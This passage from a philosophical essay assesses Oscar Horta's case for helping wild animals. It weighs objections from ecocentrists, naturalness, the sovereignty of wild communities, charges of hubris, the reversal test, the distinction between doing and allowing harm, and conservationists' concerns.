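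Katz and Horta are closer than they may seem. Katz cites Horta's early work as an example of waiting for research, but since 2013 Horta has also argued for giving aid now. Katz also concedes that "most of these interventions are not feasible today". Apart from measures such as rabies vaccination, he mainly lists what to develop first.

### How much Horta concedes

Horta's staged answer accepts, for now, the objection to gene drives and the redesign of predators. He does not claim that anyone knows enough to attempt either. Delon and Purves themselves suggest an approach that looks much like his, called adaptive management, in which people test a measure on a small scale, study the results, adjust it and expand gradually.

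They still disagree about how much research can achieve. Delon and Purves are "tempted" to think that more research would help little. Their example is an experiment on rodents that live on an isolated mountain top. The isolation makes the experiment fairly safe, but it also keeps it from even beginning to address a worldwide problem. Joining many such places together would bring the uncertainty back. Katz's ecological islands face the same difficulty.

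Models have limits too, because a model realistic enough for one place may not apply elsewhere. But Delon and Purves accept that some results hold across very different models. One is the Volterra principle, which implies that killing predators and prey at the same rate tends to increase the share of prey. They think ecologists could add some measure of welfare to such models, but leave open whether this will work.

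Their pessimism is most convincing for fish, insects and other small animals that live in connected habitats and die in enormous numbers. For these animals, Horta can offer little more than the hope that knowledge will grow. The pessimism is less convincing for foxes or deer, because biologists can follow individuals, the diseases are well known and people can stop a programme that goes wrong. Horta can decide whether to vaccinate a deer population without a model of all nature, but he needs to know what the deer would die of instead of the disease. Existing vaccination programmes could start collecting that information now.

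## Replies to the charges of arrogance and disrespect for nature

People who object on moral grounds to helping wild animals may value ecosystems, things humans did not make, or the independence of wild animals, or they may find the project arrogant. Horta gives different answers to these concerns, and some are much better than others.

### Ecosystems against individuals

Ecocentrists hold that wholes such as ecosystems and species matter morally in themselves. On the strictest version, only these wholes matter in themselves, so a starving deer is just part of how the forest works. Horta replied in 2018 that most ecocentrists do not hold this strict view. They think human suffering matters too, and they would not sacrifice grave human interests to keep an ecosystem as it is. He considers it speciesist to give up an ecosystem for humans but never for other animals whose interests are just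 as strong.

People have drained marshes to get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. This destroyed the marshes, but many ecocentrists would presumably accept it if nothing gentler could save the people who lived nearby. Anyone who accepts it agrees that preventing enough suffering can justify destroying an ecosystem, and the remaining question is how much suffering is enough. Horta thinks there may well be enough in the wild, because so many animals live there.

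An ecocentrist could answer that people owe more to one another than to wild animals, much as parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Sandler and Palmer (2025) describe several relational views of this kind in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, which reviews the debate without taking a side. Such a view favours humans because of their relationships rather than their species, so Horta's charge does not straightforwardly apply. Its defenders still have to explain why people should help a stranger on another continent but not a deer in the next field.

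Scale is a harder problem for Horta. Draining one marsh leaves others, but if suffering prevails in nature as widely as he believes, his argument counts against almost every ecosystem on Earth, because predation and competition are part of how ecosystems work. Sandler and Palmer point out that if wild lives are mostly bad and nobody can improve them, the steep decline in wild vertebrates over the past 50 years seems to be good news. Horta does not say that, but in 2013 he questioned whether habitat loss is bad because it means fewer animals will exist, on the grounds that most of those animals would have had bad lives.

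Horta also replies that ecocentrists cannot object to intervention as such, because they already intervene to conserve and restore ecosystems. They can still object to changing an ecosystem they want to keep, and Horta concedes that most of them value the ecosystems that exist now. But he points out that they rarely care about cities, industrial areas or intensively farmed land, where an immense number of animals live. Helping those animals would not require anyone to give up ecocentrism.

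### The value of what humans did not make

Some people value a forest because it arose without human design, as they might value an original painting above a perfect copy. Horta calls this view "naturocentric". He replies that a thing can be valuable because of its origin and still contain evils terrible enough to outweigh that value. He adds that the view protects only places people have hardly touched. It doesn't protect planted forests or restored wetlands, which are human products, so it leaves even more room for helping animals than ecocentrism does.

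This argument treats naturalness as all or nothing. Hampton, Newsome and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving predation*, connect wildness with animals shaping their own evolution. Foxes and owls can do that in a wood that people planted a century ago, but each further intervention could leave them less room to do so. On this view, a rabies vaccine reduces a fox's wildness only a little, since it leaves the animal's genes and way of life unchanged, while gene editing reduces it a great deal. Delon and Purves remark that directly changing an animal's genome would undermine its natural value if anything would.

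Biocentrists give moral weight to every living thing, including plants. Horta argues that they should support helping wild animals, even if they think being alive is the only good. Most living things die very young, so a biocentrist has reason to prevent an enormous number of early deaths. Preventing these deaths might leave fewer living things in the world, but Horta replies that biocentrism concerns what is good for living things, not how many there are. Similarly, caring about people does not commit anyone to creating as many of them as possible.

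Horta's argument doesn't account for how living things depend on one another's deaths. A rabbit kept alive for another year will kill many seedlings, and curing a wombat of mange kills many mites. A biocentrist who counts all these deaths may find that helping animals increases the total. Preventing births isn't obviously a benefit either. If being alive is the only good, a seedling that lived for a week had something good, and its early death means only that it could have had more. The argument works much better for biocentrists who also care about suffering, but that concern already gives them Horta's main reason for helping animals.

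### Wild animals as sovereign communities

Donaldson and Kymlicka object on behalf of the animals, whose communities they regard as sovereign. In *Zoopolis*, they count a community as competent to be sovereign if it can respond to the challenges it faces and gives its members a social setting in which they can grow and flourish. As Horta reads them, people may vaccinate a population against a lethal epidemic, because the animals can then go back to running their own lives, but may not change who eats what, even if they could do so harmlessly.

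Horta replied in 2013 that most wild animals meet neither condition. A population of frogs may last for centuries, but nearly all the frogs in it die young, so the individuals are hardly competent to deal with what they face. Most animals also belong to no group that makes decisions, though some groups have leaders who choose where to migrate. Predators and prey in the same wood form a community only in the ecologist's sense, and Horta says they are no more a political community than two armies at war. He compares their situation to a permanent humanitarian catastrophe, or to a failed state with no better past to restore.

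Horta also argued that Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka cannot hold that dependence is bad in itself, because they accept in *Zoopolis* that a dog can live well while depending on people. They had compared interference with wild animals to Nazi Germany's invasion of Poland. Horta replied that such invasions are wrong because the invaders serve themselves at the expense of the people they invade, which is not true of humanitarian help.

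The failed-state comparison is imperfect because outsiders who help a failed state are supposed to leave. People might have to manage wild animals indefinitely if the animals have no better past to restore and no government to take over. Sandler and Palmer report that some critics see a colonialist logic in such plans, in which a small and probably affluent group claims to know what is best for others. Horta can answer that colonial rulers took power from people who could govern themselves, which tadpoles cannot do. This answer is weaker for elephants, which live long lives in close social groups. He says that such animals are rare, and that their sovereignty does not justify abandoning the many small animals around them.

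Consent raises a similar difficulty. A trapped dog may fight its rescuers, but it would presumably accept their help if it understood what they were doing. Horta thinks that anyone who reasons this way about feeding one starving animal must reason the same way about feeding a whole population. That seems right about food, but it is much harder to say what a lion would want if it understood a proposal to give it descendants that do not hunt.

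### Two kinds of hubris

People who accuse Horta's side of hubris may have in mind either overestimating one's skill or treating others as one's property. A surgeon who treats her patients as her property is arrogant even if she never makes a mistake. Sandler and Palmer report both charges against "paradise engineering", a name some advocates use for redesigning nature to benefit animals. Critics say that its supporters underestimate how complex ecosystems are, and that the project embraces human domination of the nonhuman world.

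The help that wild animals already receive largely answers the charge of overconfidence. Rabies vaccination has a long record, and people can stop dropping vaccine baits if something goes wrong. Horta also wants large-scale action to wait until people know more.

It does less to answer the charge of domination. Spraying water on an overheated bat does not look much like dominating nature, but a critic may care about the helpers' ultimate aims. Martha Nussbaum, another philosopher who supports helping wild animals, has called for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just". Horta would also support deliberately changing whole ecosystems if research made it safe. His point that people already reshape nature for their own ends is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the urge to control nature caused the ecological crisis.

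Horta could give a better reply by comparing help for wild animals to medicine. Parents who have a baby vaccinated interfere with a natural process without the baby's consent, but hardly anyone calls this domination, because the parents do it for the baby's sake. A critic would have to explain why similar care for a fox is different. It is much easier to make the case against gene drives, because people who use them go beyond treating an animal and decide what kind of animal should exist.

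### The reversal test

Some resistance to helping wild animals may be status quo bias, a preference for how things are merely because they are that way. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect it. Under this test, someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction considers whether it would be good to change it in the other. If both changes seem bad, that person should explain why the present amount is about the best possible.

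Horta and Teran cite the test, but their replies, as Animal Ethics summarises them, rest on examples of help that people can already give. The philosopher Catia Faria relies more on the test in *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2023), where she uses it against the claims that intervention would backfire or achieve nothing. Suppose a critic says that reducing disease among deer would make things worse overall. If more disease would not make things better either, deer must already have about the right amount, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

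This is a good reply to someone who is sure that help will backfire. It does not refute Delon and Purves, who say only that nobody can predict whether a large intervention would increase or reduce suffering. It has almost no force against someone who values a forest because nobody designed it, since that person can object that a deliberate change in either direction would impose a human design. Milburn (2023), in a review of Catia Faria's *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, makes the related point that a critic can oppose an intervention because it would damage something valuable, without believing that the present situation is the best possible.

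Animal Ethics suggests asking instead whether anyone would want to make animals struggle to survive if they did not already do so. Presumably nobody would, but people sometimes want to preserve things they would not create. Nobody today would build a medieval town centre, with its dark houses and steep stairs, yet many people would object to knocking one down. The comparison is limited because starving to death is far worse than living in a dark house.

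### Doing harm and allowing it

If people release a gene drive and predators starve as a result, those people have done harm, whereas by leaving nature alone they would only have allowed it. Delon and Purves point out that common-sense morality treats doing harm as worse, which is why a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save several others. On a moderate version of this view, people may cause harm only to prevent a great deal more.

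Horta's no-greater-harm condition is less strict than one that gives causing harm more weight than allowing it. A measure that prevents 100 painful deaths and causes 60 meets his condition. But if causing a death counts twice as heavily as allowing one, the 60 deaths count as 120 and the measure fails the stricter condition. In general, if causing harm counts w times as heavily as allowing it, a measure must prevent more than w times the harm it causes.

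Vaccination should usually pass this stricter test, because it directly harms very few animals. The deaths of the extra voles that a healthy fox eats are harder to classify, since the fox kills them and the vaccinators only make this possible. The distinction favours Horta in the case of returning predators to places where people have wiped them out. Delon and Purves note that this would count as doing harm, and Horta is among those who oppose it.

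### What conservationists fear

Many conservationists already accept limits on how they may treat animals, and some choose traps that kill quickly over slow poisons. Sandler and Palmer compare this to informed consent, which restricts what doctors may do but does not change the purpose of medicine. The movement against wild animal suffering would change the purpose of conservation. Managers would have to ask whether protected areas are good for the animals inside them, and whether captive breeding is still justified.

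Horta's examples show how uncertain his support for conservation would be. He thinks that protecting elephants may reduce suffering, because they eat plants that would otherwise feed many small, short-lived animals. Whales may have the opposite effect, because their faeces fertilise the plankton that other animals depend on. A conservationist might welcome Horta's support for protecting elephants, but could lose it if new research suggested that elephants increase suffering.

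Hampton and colleagues worry about the existing practice of treating animals that predators or prey have wounded. They list nine cases from Kenya between January and July 2024. Vets caught and anaesthetised three lions, three black rhinos and three plains zebras, cleaned their wounds and gave them antibiotics. If this became common, Hampton and colleagues argue, vultures and other scavengers would lose food, and prey would no longer face the evolutionary pressure that gave many of them speed or horns. Wider use of antibiotics could breed resistant bacteria. In some poor countries, wild animals might receive better medical care than people do.

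Treating nine animals will not cause any of this, and three of them were lions, so the vets were not trying to end predation. Hampton and colleagues accept that treatment on this scale may look harmless, but they worry that it could lead to projects to turn predators into plant-eaters. Slippery-slope arguments are often weak, but this one has some support because the advocates themselves hope that small measures will lead to larger ones. Horta wrote in 2013 that vaccination, feeding and rescue can help spread concern for wild animals.

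### Answering the objections or postponing them

Horta and Teran's claim that the normative objections fail against present aid is a little too strong. Animal Ethics is more careful in one part of its summary, where it says that the measures in its survey can avoid "some of the main normative objections". This weaker claim is about right, because help in cities does not threaten the ecosystems that ecocentrists want to protect, and *Zoopolis* allows vaccination. Few respondents in the survey named interference with nature as an obstacle, which also fits the weaker claim.

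People can support helping wild animals now without sharing Horta's view of nature. Milburn doubts that people have a duty to reduce the suffering of distant wild animals, and he thinks nobody may shoot a lion to save a gazelle. But he says that someone with views like his may have reason to welcome measures that reduce suffering and respect animals' rights.

Such agreement does not extend to large-scale action. Once people can transform whole ecosystems, ecocentrists will have much more to lose, and Horta will need his argument that suffering can outweigh what they value. In *Nature without Suffering*, Bruers, Davis and colleagues try to reduce this conflict by arguing that turning carnivores into herbivores would preserve biodiversity better than other ways of ending predation. If they are right, some ecocentrists might be persuaded, but people who value wildness would still have just as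 much reason to object.

Much of this dispute can reasonably wait until someone can act on that scale. Part of it comes up sooner, though, because advocates also support investment in biotechnology, according to Sandler and Palmer. Anyone who funds research on a gene drive to reduce wild animals' fertility should first ask whether it would be right to use one that worked.
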